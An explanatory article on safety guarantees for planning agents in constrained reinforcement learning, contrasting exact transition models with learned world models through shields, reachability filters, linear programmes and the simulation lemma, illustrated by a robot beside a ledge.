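# Safety Guarantees for Planning: Known Transition Models and Learned World Models

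## Planning with a model of how the world responds

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A chess program looks several moves ahead before choosing one, and a robot arm can compare hundreds of candidate motions in software before it moves. Both need a rule for what follows from each action. The rules of chess specify this completely. Nobody can write a complete rule for a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects, so engineers commonly fit one to recorded data, usually with a neural network (a function with many adjustable numerical parameters). The result is called a learned world model.

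A large body of theory shows that planning agents can respect safety limits, such as staying clear of obstacles. Many of the proofs assume that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions, or knows how far its model of those responses can be wrong. Neural networks fitted to data come with no guarantee that they are exact and no known limit on their error, but they already control robot arms and heavy machinery.

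### One example and its terms

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates safe learning with a small car that must cross a yard to a goal without touching the old tyres in its way. The car's *state* is its position, heading and speed at one moment. An *action* is a setting of the steering and throttle for the next fraction of a second. The *transition model*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, so it covers wheel grip, motor lag and anything else that affects how the car responds. A *policy* $\pi$ picks an action in every state; it may be a trained network or a search that runs afresh at each step. The *reward* $r$ is a number the car receives at each step, here its progress towards the goal. The safety requirement limits the *constraint cost* $c$, which is 1 for each step in which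 the car touches a tyre and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call the whole package a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, P) \le d, \qquad J_r(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $J_r$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_c$ is its expected total constraint cost, and $d$ is the limit on $J_c$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes each step count for less than the one before in both totals. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps.

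Both sums depend on the transition model $P$. If the car plans with a learned model $\hat P$ instead, it computes $J_r(\pi, \hat P)$ and $J_c(\pi, \hat P)$. A policy can then stay within the limit under $\hat P$ but exceed it under $P$.

A car with only a camera has to infer its state from the history of images and actions, because one image does not reveal its speed or the grip of the ground. This case is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

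### What the agent knows about the transition model

Sometimes the agent has an exact transition model. The standard examples are board games and small artificial worlds that a researcher has fully specified. Dynamic programming can then solve the problem in principle by working out the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) recounts that the game-playing program AlphaZero planned with the known rules of its games but also relied on learning to improve its policy. Planning with an exact model can still take a lot of computation, but the model makes it possible to calculate whether a policy respects the limit.

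In other work the agent does not know the transition model but does know how wrong its estimate can be. Vignola and colleagues start from a rough estimate of the car's dynamics and assume a known bound on its mismatch with the true dynamics $f$. They then update the estimate with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns an error margin along with each prediction. Under their assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, each component of the prediction satisfies

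$$|\mu_n(s,a) - f(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for all states and actions and after every round $n$ of data collection. Here $\mu_n$ is the updated estimate, $\sigma_n$ its reported margin and $\beta_n$ a factor that the theory supplies. A model with this property is a calibrated model. The planner can then insist on plans that meet the constraint under every transition function still inside the bounds, which is how *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) sets up its search. The initial bound has to come from outside the data. Vignola and colleagues are frank about this: with no structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

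Most large systems learn their transition model as a neural network, and no theorem limits its error in the states that a plan will reach. Good accuracy on test data is evidence about the model's accuracy in similar states. For example, the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers Gaussian processes, but their version for high-dimensional tasks uses a set of neural networks instead, and the evidence for its safety is experimental.

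### How engineers train a world model

Training starts from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. Engineers then adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\hat P_\theta$ until it assigns high probability to what actually happened. The standard loss, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, writes it, is

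$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded transitions. This is an average over the data. A serious error in a rare state barely raises it, and an error in a state that the data lacks does not raise it at all. The same article warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed dataset.

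A planner predicts many steps ahead by feeding the model's outputs back in as inputs. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. A model that is accurate over one step can still drift over fifty, so some developers also train on rollouts, comparing a whole predicted sequence with the recorded one.

### Searching with the model, or training a policy inside it

A planner can use a world model to search for actions at the moment of decision. It proposes many action sequences, predicts a rollout for each, scores the rollouts and keeps the best. A common procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, selects the few that score highest, re-centres and narrows the distribution around them, and repeats. The agent carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this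 loop model predictive control. Replanning often from real observations corrects some of the drift in the model's predictions, but the model's errors still affect each new search.

The other way is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. A learning algorithm tries out actions in the world model instead of the real environment, and the policy improves by trial and error. The heavy computation happens during training, and in operation the policy only has to react. If the goal changes, a trained policy may need retraining, whereas a searching agent adapts at once. Some systems combine the two, with a learned policy proposing actions and a search refining them.

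Both uses favour plans that score highly under the model, including plans that the model overrates. This can lead to model exploitation, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines as the agent preferring one policy to another under the model when the true transition model implies the reverse.

### Randomness and ignorance

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. On loose gravel, for example, the car's wheels slip a little differently each time, and more driving won't make the slip predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience. If the car has never driven on wet ground, its predictions there are uncertain, but an hour of driving in the rain would improve them. A planner can weigh aleatoric uncertainty as ordinary odds, whereas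 epistemic uncertainty means that its estimates of the odds may be wrong.

The boundary depends on what the model can observe. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out that a quantity the model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise for that model. For example, a single photograph of a floor may not indicate its friction, but a few frames of an object sliding across it can.

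### Three kinds of learned model

The oldest of the three kinds still in wide use predicts physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, the probabilistic ensemble. It consists of several neural networks, each of which trains on its own resampled version of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and ensemble disagreement, the spread among the networks' predictions, estimates epistemic uncertainty. In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained such an ensemble from scratch on an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator. After 40 minutes of operation, the machine followed its paths with a mean error below one centimetre. To save computing time, their planner searches using only the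 average of the ensemble's predictions, so disagreement is available but does not affect a plan's score.

Recurrent latent models start from camera images. They compress each image, together with a memory of what came before, into a short list of numbers called a latent state, and predict how that state changes. The best-known design, the recurrent state-space model, combines a deterministic memory with a random component. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four parts, which infer the latent state from observations, predict the next latent state, reconstruct the image and predict the reward. New images correct the latent state while the agent acts, but none arrive during an imagined rollout, so the part that predicts the next latent state runs without correction. The Dreamer agents train their policies in such rollouts. The third version, presented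 in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues), outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for instance in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and as a baseline in the excavator study. Its successor, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent design with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from recorded data alone.

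The newest kind of world model uses a large vision network, trained beforehand, to compress images. Developers keep this encoder's parameters fixed and train only a predictor that maps the encoded scene and an action to the next encoded scene. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to that picture in the encoder's feature space. V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), applies the same idea to a robot arm, with a predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot video. Its developers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. The cap is a manual way of keeping the planner within the training support, the states and actions that the data covers well. This line of work is growing quickly. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez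 and colleagues, 2026) scaled the predictor to 8 billion parameters and trained it on data from 12 robot platforms.

Frozen-encoder models are the hardest of the three to use in safety proofs. They predict a single point without probabilities, so a planner cannot determine the chance of a collision from one prediction. Their errors are also measured as distances between encoded images, and training does not tie those distances to physical clearance from an obstacle.

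### What a safety guarantee can promise

Safety guarantees can differ in when they apply. Many algorithms for constrained problems guarantee safety only for the final policy, and may break the limit many times during learning. That is acceptable if all the learning happens in a simulator, but such a guarantee doesn't protect someone standing beside an excavator while it learns. A guarantee during learning covers every policy the agent tries. Vignola and colleagues, for example, require $J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d$ in every episode $n$, including the first.

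Guarantees also differ in what they limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of limit. The most popular bounds the expected total cost, which is an average over many runs. Suppose the car may touch a tyre for 0.1 steps per run on average. It meets this limit if it grazes a tyre for one step in every tenth run, but also if it drives cleanly 99 times and then stays wedged against a tyre for ten steps in the hundredth run. Discounting loosens the limit further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of one at the start. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider limits on expected cost insufficient in many applications.

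An expected cost can still bound the probability of any violation if the cost counts unsafe steps. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the probability of a violation below $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this form for runs of fixed length $T$ and shows that discounting adds an error of at most order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The method is conservative and also rejects some policies whose true probability of a violation is acceptable.

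A stricter requirement is that the constraint hold at every step of every run. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets this requirement for all future time and every intermediate policy, in an environment without randomness. The lack of randomness matters because if noise can push the car any distance, however rarely, no policy can guarantee that the car will never touch a tyre.

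In the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, "with high probability" refers to the chance that the conditions of the mathematical argument hold, not to the chance of a collision. One of these conditions is that the sampled models include one close enough to the true dynamics. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can still hit a tyre.

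## What can be proved when the transition model is exact

Consider a robot that has to reach a door. A short route runs beside a ledge for three steps, and at each step the robot slips and falls with probability 0.04. Once on this route, it cannot turn back. A detour takes longer but carries no risk. The safety requirement is that the probability of a fall stay at or below 0.05. The short route violates it, because the chance of at least one slip is

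$$1 - 0.96^3 = 0.115.$$

A planner with the true slip rate can calculate this before the robot moves. Four constructions extend such calculations to larger problems, each with a proof of safety. Every proof assumes that the model's predictions match what will happen.

### Solving for visit frequencies

A constrained Markov decision process is awkward to solve directly because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent visits other states. The classical method, which Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore solves for visit frequencies instead of a policy. The visit frequency $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

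Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The problem thus becomes a linear programme, in which a solver maximises a linear function under linear constraints. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives it in matrix form. With the sums written out and the constraint expressed as a limit on cost, it reads

$$\begin{aligned}
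\max_{\rho \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,\\
& \sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability that a run starts in $s'$. The first constraint is the safety limit. The second is a bookkeeping rule, under which visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from other states. The arrivals depend on $P$, and this is where the transition model enters. From the solution $\rho^*$, the policy follows by division: $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho^*(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho^*(s,a')$.

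The proof shows that the visit frequencies of any policy satisfy the bookkeeping equations, and that any solution of the equations gives the true visit frequencies of the policy obtained from it. The programme therefore searches over exactly the behaviour that the agent can achieve, and its optimum gives the most reward possible within the limit.

The converse holds only if the $P$ in the equations also governs the real robot. Otherwise, the robot's visits will not occur in the proportions given by $\rho^*$, and the cost in the programme is not the cost the robot incurs. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) therefore introduces a version of the programme for known transition probabilities.

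In the ledge example, let $x$ be the fraction of runs in which the robot takes the short route. The task is short enough that discounting is unnecessary, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the corresponding equations for a fixed number of steps. They yield $x$ visits to the first ledge step, $0.96x$ to the second and $0.9216x$ to the third, and a total of $0.115x$ falls. The limit requires $0.115x \le 0.05$, so $x$ can be at most 0.43. Since the short route earns more reward, the optimal policy chooses the route at random and takes the ledge in 43% of runs. This meets the requirement exactly, although each trip along the ledge is as dangerous as before. If choosing at random is unacceptable, the requirement needs to change.

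The programme needs one variable for each state-action pair. A grid of 400 squares with four actions gives 1,600 variables, which is easy to solve. But a machine with six continuous state variables, each divided into 50 values, has more than 15 billion states.

### Shields and risk budgets

A shield computes in advance which actions keep the probability of a violation below a limit, and blocks all others, whatever policy proposes them. A learning algorithm can experiment freely with the remaining actions. In an example from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), a robot crosses a room where a janitor moves at random. The model gives the probabilities of both their movements, but the cost of moving on each floor surface is unknown. The planner first computes a set of safe choices, and the robot learns the costs while choosing only from that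 set.

The calculation starts from the lowest achievable risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write $\beta(s)$ for the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is the smallest solution of

$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

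A computer can find $\beta$ by applying the equation repeatedly. If the estimates start at zero in the safe states, they rise towards $\beta$, so stopping early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives an upper bound.

A simple shield, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks any action that raises the probability of a violation by more than a threshold $\delta$ over the safest action available. However, small risks accumulate. If the robot could step away from the ledge at any point, each step would add a risk of only 0.04, so a shield that checked one step at a time against a threshold of 0.05 would allow all three. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three successive risks of 0.1 compound to 0.271, and proves that shields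 of this type do not guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps a running risk budget $q$, which begins at the overall limit $p$. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget $q'(s')$ to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

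The risk budgets the agent assigns to states cannot exceed its current budget on average, and each state's budget must be at least the unavoidable risk there. An unsafe state therefore receives a budget of 1.

By their theorem, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $p$, whatever policy the agent follows within the shield. This follows by induction. Suppose that from any state with budget $q$, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most $q$. Over $n+1$ steps, the probability is an average over the possible next states, so it is at most $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s')$, which the first condition keeps at or below $q$. The average uses the robot's true transition probabilities, so the condition guarantees the bound only if the shield used the same $P$.

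On the ledge, the fallen state needs a budget of 1, and the state after the first step needs at least $1 - 0.96^2 = 0.078$. Setting out on the short route would therefore use at least $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.078 = 0.115$, so the shield blocks it. The agent may still choose between the routes at random, taking the short one with a probability of up to the same 43%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in small artificial worlds. In one of them, a robot must get past lava on a 20-by-20 grid, where each move goes in a random wrong direction with probability 0.04 and the limit on the probability of falling in is 0.01. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and still earned nearly the maximum reward, though it learned more slowly than an unshielded agent. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning did not maximise the reward in every world. The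 experiments show that the method is practical when the probabilities are available, as they are in a world with written rules, but the researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

The transition model has to be exact only for the part of the world that matters for safety. In the Pac-Man example, the shield's model includes the ghost but leaves out the coins, since coins don't affect safety. The model still has more than 100,000 states.

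Heck and colleagues prove that even with an exact model, no shield can always enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a violation and also leave every acceptable policy alone. They use the following argument. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms, each offering a safe action and a reckless one that is certain to cause a violation. A policy that is reckless in just one room meets the limit, while a policy that is reckless in both is certain to cause a violation. A shield observes only the room that the robot has entered. If it blocks the reckless action there, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action in the other room, which interferes with a different acceptable policy. The budget method avoids this problem by making the agent declare beforehand how it divides its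 risk between the rooms.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Engineers often want vehicles and robot arms never to collide, not just to collide rarely. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which collisions can be avoided forever. Its basic form assumes deterministic dynamics, $s' = f(s,a)$, and requires a margin $\ell(s)$, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative in a collision.

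Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define the safety value function as

$$V(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

This is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A collision is avoidable exactly when $V(s) \ge 0$. The function satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

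$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

In other words, the worst margin is either the present one or the worst one still to come under the best action.

The solution can serve as a safety filter. When the task controller proposes an action $a$, the filter calculates $V(f(s,a))$. If the result is at least zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action whose next state has the highest value. If $V(s) \ge 0$, both terms in the minimum are at least zero, so the robot is not in a collision and has at least one action that leads to another state with $V \ge 0$. The same reasoning applies to that state and every state after it. This safety proof needs the true dynamics at the step that equates the robot's next state with $f(s,a)$.

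A robot driving straight at a wall shows what happens when the transition model is wrong. At distance $x$ and speed $v$, with maximum braking rate $b$, the safety value is $x - v^2/(2b)$, the gap that remains after an emergency stop. At 1.5 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the filter has to intervene 1.125 metres from the wall. If a wet floor reduces the braking rate to 0.8 metres per second squared, a robot that starts braking at that distance hits the wall at about 0.67 metres per second.

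Engineers can account for uncertainty by adding a disturbance, such as wind, and assuming that it always takes its worst value within known bounds. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to random environments. Their perfect safety filter allows an action only if every next state with any chance of occurring lies in the largest region where the robot can stay safe forever, so it rejects the ledge at any positive slip rate. The probability of failure is then zero, both during and after training. They also prove that the best policy under the filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

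Standard solvers store $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. Faster hardware raises this limit only a little. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles four variables, with 51 grid points each, in 0.22 seconds. Six variables at the same resolution need 17.6 billion points. At the same speed per point, the solver would take about ten minutes, and a single copy of the grid would take up about 70 gigabytes. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, which is far too many for a grid.

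Neural networks can approximate the value function without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. But the short proof above requires $V$ to satisfy the Bellman equation at every state the robot visits, and a trained network satisfies it only approximately. Weekly and Bayen note that a neural value function is quick to evaluate but harder to certify.

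### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

The predictive safety filter avoids computing a value for every state. At each time step it looks for one plan that begins with the proposed action, or something close to it, and ends somewhere safe. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) first present a "nominal" version, which assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics, and then extend it to models with bounded errors. For a proposed action $a^{\text{prop}}$, the nominal filter solves

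$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\quad & \lVert a^{\text{prop}} - a_0 \rVert\\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_0 = \text{the current state},\qquad s_{i+1} = \hat f(s_i,a_i),\\
& s_i \in \mathcal{X},\quad a_i \in \mathcal{U},\quad (s_i,a_i) \in \mathcal{Z},\quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_T .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the states that meet the safety requirement, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions that the machine can physically perform. The plan must also stay inside $\mathcal{Z}$, a region of states and actions where the model is exact. It must end in the terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}_T$, from which a known backup controller can meet the requirement indefinitely. For a car on level ground, this set could be all states where the car is stationary and clear of obstacles, with the brake as the backup controller. As in model predictive control, the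 filter carries out only $a_0$ and then plans again.

The filter must always have a safe action available, even if at some step the search finds no new plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger show this by induction:

1. Suppose that at time $k-1$ the filter found a plan $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ that meets all the conditions, and carried out $a_0$.
2. The plan stays inside $\mathcal{Z}$, where $\hat f = f$, so the real state at time $k$ is exactly the state that the model predicted.
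3. The rest of the plan, $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$, therefore still works. From the real state, it leads to the terminal set in $N-1$ steps without breaking any constraint.
4. If the search finds no new plan of $N$ steps at time $k$, the filter can solve the problem with $N-1$ steps instead, since at least one solution exists. After another failure it uses $N-2$ steps, and so on.
5. If the number of steps reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set and the backup controller takes over.

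Step 2 assumes the transition model is exact. If the real state differs slightly from the predicted one, the remaining actions start from the wrong state and may miss the terminal set or hit something on the way. For its base case, the induction also needs a safe plan to exist when the filter is first switched on.

This filter avoids the grid, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every time step and is sometimes more cautious than necessary. It modifies any action after which the system cannot reach the terminal set within $N$ steps, even if the action is safe. A larger terminal set reduces this problem. The largest valid one is the safe set from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out, but finding it brings back the exponential computation.

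### The ledge with a learned slip rate

Now suppose that the robot's slip rate is estimated from a log of 100 steps beside the ledge, one of which ended in a slip, so the learned model's slip rate is 0.01. An estimate this low can arise by chance even with a true rate of 0.04, because a log of 100 steps would then contain at most one slip about 9% of the time. The planner computes $1 - 0.99^3 = 0.030$, which is below the limit, and certifies the short route.

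| | With the true model | With the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Slip probability per step | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Computed probability of a fall on the short route | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| Is the short route within the limit of 0.05? | No | Yes |
| Share of runs that the linear programme sends along the ledge | 43% | 100% |
| Real probability of a fall under the resulting policy | 0.05 | 0.115 |

The proof is valid, but the real robot is unsafe because it falls in more than one run in nine. The linear programme found the best policy for a world with a slip rate of 0.01, and a shield built from the same model would enforce the limit in that world. Heck and colleagues include this qualification when they describe shields as making an agent's decisions safe "within the assumed model".

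The theorem is still useful because it isolates the model as the assumption to check. If the software implements the algorithm correctly and the robot still falls too often, the transition model is wrong, and engineers need not suspect the reward or the learning algorithm. The calculation also shows how accurate the model has to be. The short route meets the limit as long as the true slip rate is no higher than 0.017, and a robot on a safety line can test that. A run of 176 steps without a slip would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, provided that slips are independent and the test conditions match those of real use. Testing one slip rate is easy, but a neural network that predicts the next state from any state and action has no single number to test.

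The constructions are sensitive to different errors. The linear programme and the probabilistic shield depend on the size of each probability, so underestimating a slip rate is enough to make their results wrong. The perfect filter of Oh and colleagues depends only on which next states are possible. It rejects the ledge under both models in the table, but would accept it under a model that gave a slip zero probability, as could happen if the model were fitted to a log with no slips. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its shield can be conservative at first and adapts as the estimates become more precise.

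Planning with the average of all the models that fit the data is not enough either. Suppose that, given the robot's data, the door on its way home is equally likely to always open or to never open. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is almost certain to get home. But there is a 50% chance that the door never opens and the robot is stuck for good. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give a similar counterexample with two equally likely models in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, where a policy is safe under the averaged model but unsafe once the planner accounts for its uncertainty about the true model.

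## How model error grows into value error and wrong rankings

On the ledge, an error of 0.03 in the learned slip rate made the computed probability of a fall over three steps 0.085 too low. Most plans are much longer, and the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can grow, given the model's error at each step and the length of the plan. A small error can also cause the model to rank the worse of two plans higher, and recent work shows that this is almost unavoidable.

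### Measuring the error at one step

The usual measure is the total variation distance between the true transition model $P$ and the learned one $\hat P$:

$$\delta = \max_{s,a}\ \frac12 \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

On the ledge, the two models differ by 0.03 on the probability of a slip and by 0.03 on the probability of a safe step. Half the sum of these differences is 0.03. Halving corrects for double counting, since any probability missing from one outcome appears in another.

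At every step, the two models agree on at least $1-\delta$ of the probability. If a quantity always lies between 0 and $L$, their predictions of its average after one step therefore differ by at most $\delta L$. The definition takes the maximum over all states and actions, so $\delta$ is the model's worst-case error.

### The simulation lemma

Take one policy and calculate its expected total reward from each state, $V(s)$ under the true model and $\hat V(s)$ under the learned one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ neither total can exceed $H$. The reward at the present step is the same in both calculations and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

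$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

The difference in the first bracket comes from predicting the next state wrongly. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $H$, it is at most $\delta H$. The other term is the error inherited from later states. If $E$ is the largest error in any state, then

$$E \le \gamma\delta H + \gamma E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{\gamma\delta H}{1-\gamma} = H(H-1)\,\delta.$$

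The planning horizon appears twice in the bound on value error because a longer plan gives the model more chances to be wrong, and each wrong transition can affect more of the later reward.

Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in 2002, while working out how often a learning agent must try each action before it can plan with its estimated probabilities. They limited the error in each transition probability separately, so their condition becomes stricter as the number of states grows. The number of visits per state they prove sufficient rises with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the required visits to each by 16.

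With $H = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 99, while the total reward is at most 100. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 495, which is too large to rule anything out.

### A tighter version

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this weakness to the recursion. The recursion adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the misplaced total exceeds the whole probability of 1.

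Their proof follows the probability on which the two models still agree. After one step they share at least $1-\delta$ of it. Of that shared part, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ remains shared after the next step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. Only the rest can cause an error, and it can cost at most one unit of reward per step. Adding this up over time gives

$$E \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big) = \frac{H(H-1)\,\delta}{1+(H-1)\,\delta}.$$

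For an effective horizon of 100, the two versions compare as follows.

| Model error $\delta$ | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The new bound never exceeds the largest possible total reward, but for accurate models it is nearly the same as the old one. No tighter bound is possible using $\delta$ and $H$ alone, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In one model, an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. If the second model is the true world and the first is the learned model, the planner overestimates the policy's value by the full amount in the table.

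A policy chosen with the wrong model can fall short of the best policy by up to $2E$, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by $E$ and overestimate the value of the chosen one by $E$. At $\delta = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, that is a loss of up to 18 units of reward out of 100.

### Adding an error margin to a safety limit

Nothing in either proof depends on the reward being something desirable. If the constraint cost also lies between 0 and 1 at each step, the same bound applies to it:

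$$J_c(\pi, P) \le J_c(\pi, \hat P) + E.$$

A planner can therefore keep the true cost below the limit $d$ by keeping the computed cost below $d - E$. This works only if $E$ is smaller than $d$, which is hard to meet. For the car that is allowed to touch a tyre for 0.1 steps on average, with costs discounted over an effective horizon of 100, $\delta$ must be below about 0.00001.

The margin is smaller when the requirement limits the probability of any violation within $n$ steps. By the overlap argument, the true and computed probabilities then differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, and so by at most $n\delta$. On the ledge, the learned model gives a 0.030 probability of a fall. Adding a margin of $3 \times 0.03$ gives 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the planner rejects the short route. Using $1-(1-0.03)^3$ as the margin instead gives 0.117, compared with the true value of 0.115.

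The correction requires knowing the 0.03, but here we can estimate a similar bound from the data. If we observe one slip in 100 independent steps, we can say with 95% confidence that the true slip rate is at most 0.047, so the learned rate of 0.01 is at most 0.037 too low. Using 0.037 gives a corrected probability of about 0.14, and the planner again rejects the route.

But a single worst-case $\delta$ also makes the planner reject safe routes. Suppose the detour takes ten steps across a flat floor. If the planner has only one error bound for the whole building, $\delta = 0.03$, it has to allow for that error on every step, and the margin for the detour comes to 0.26. The planner would reject the safe route as well, and the robot would stay where it is. To accept the detour, the planner needs a smaller error bound for the flat floor than for the area beside the ledge.

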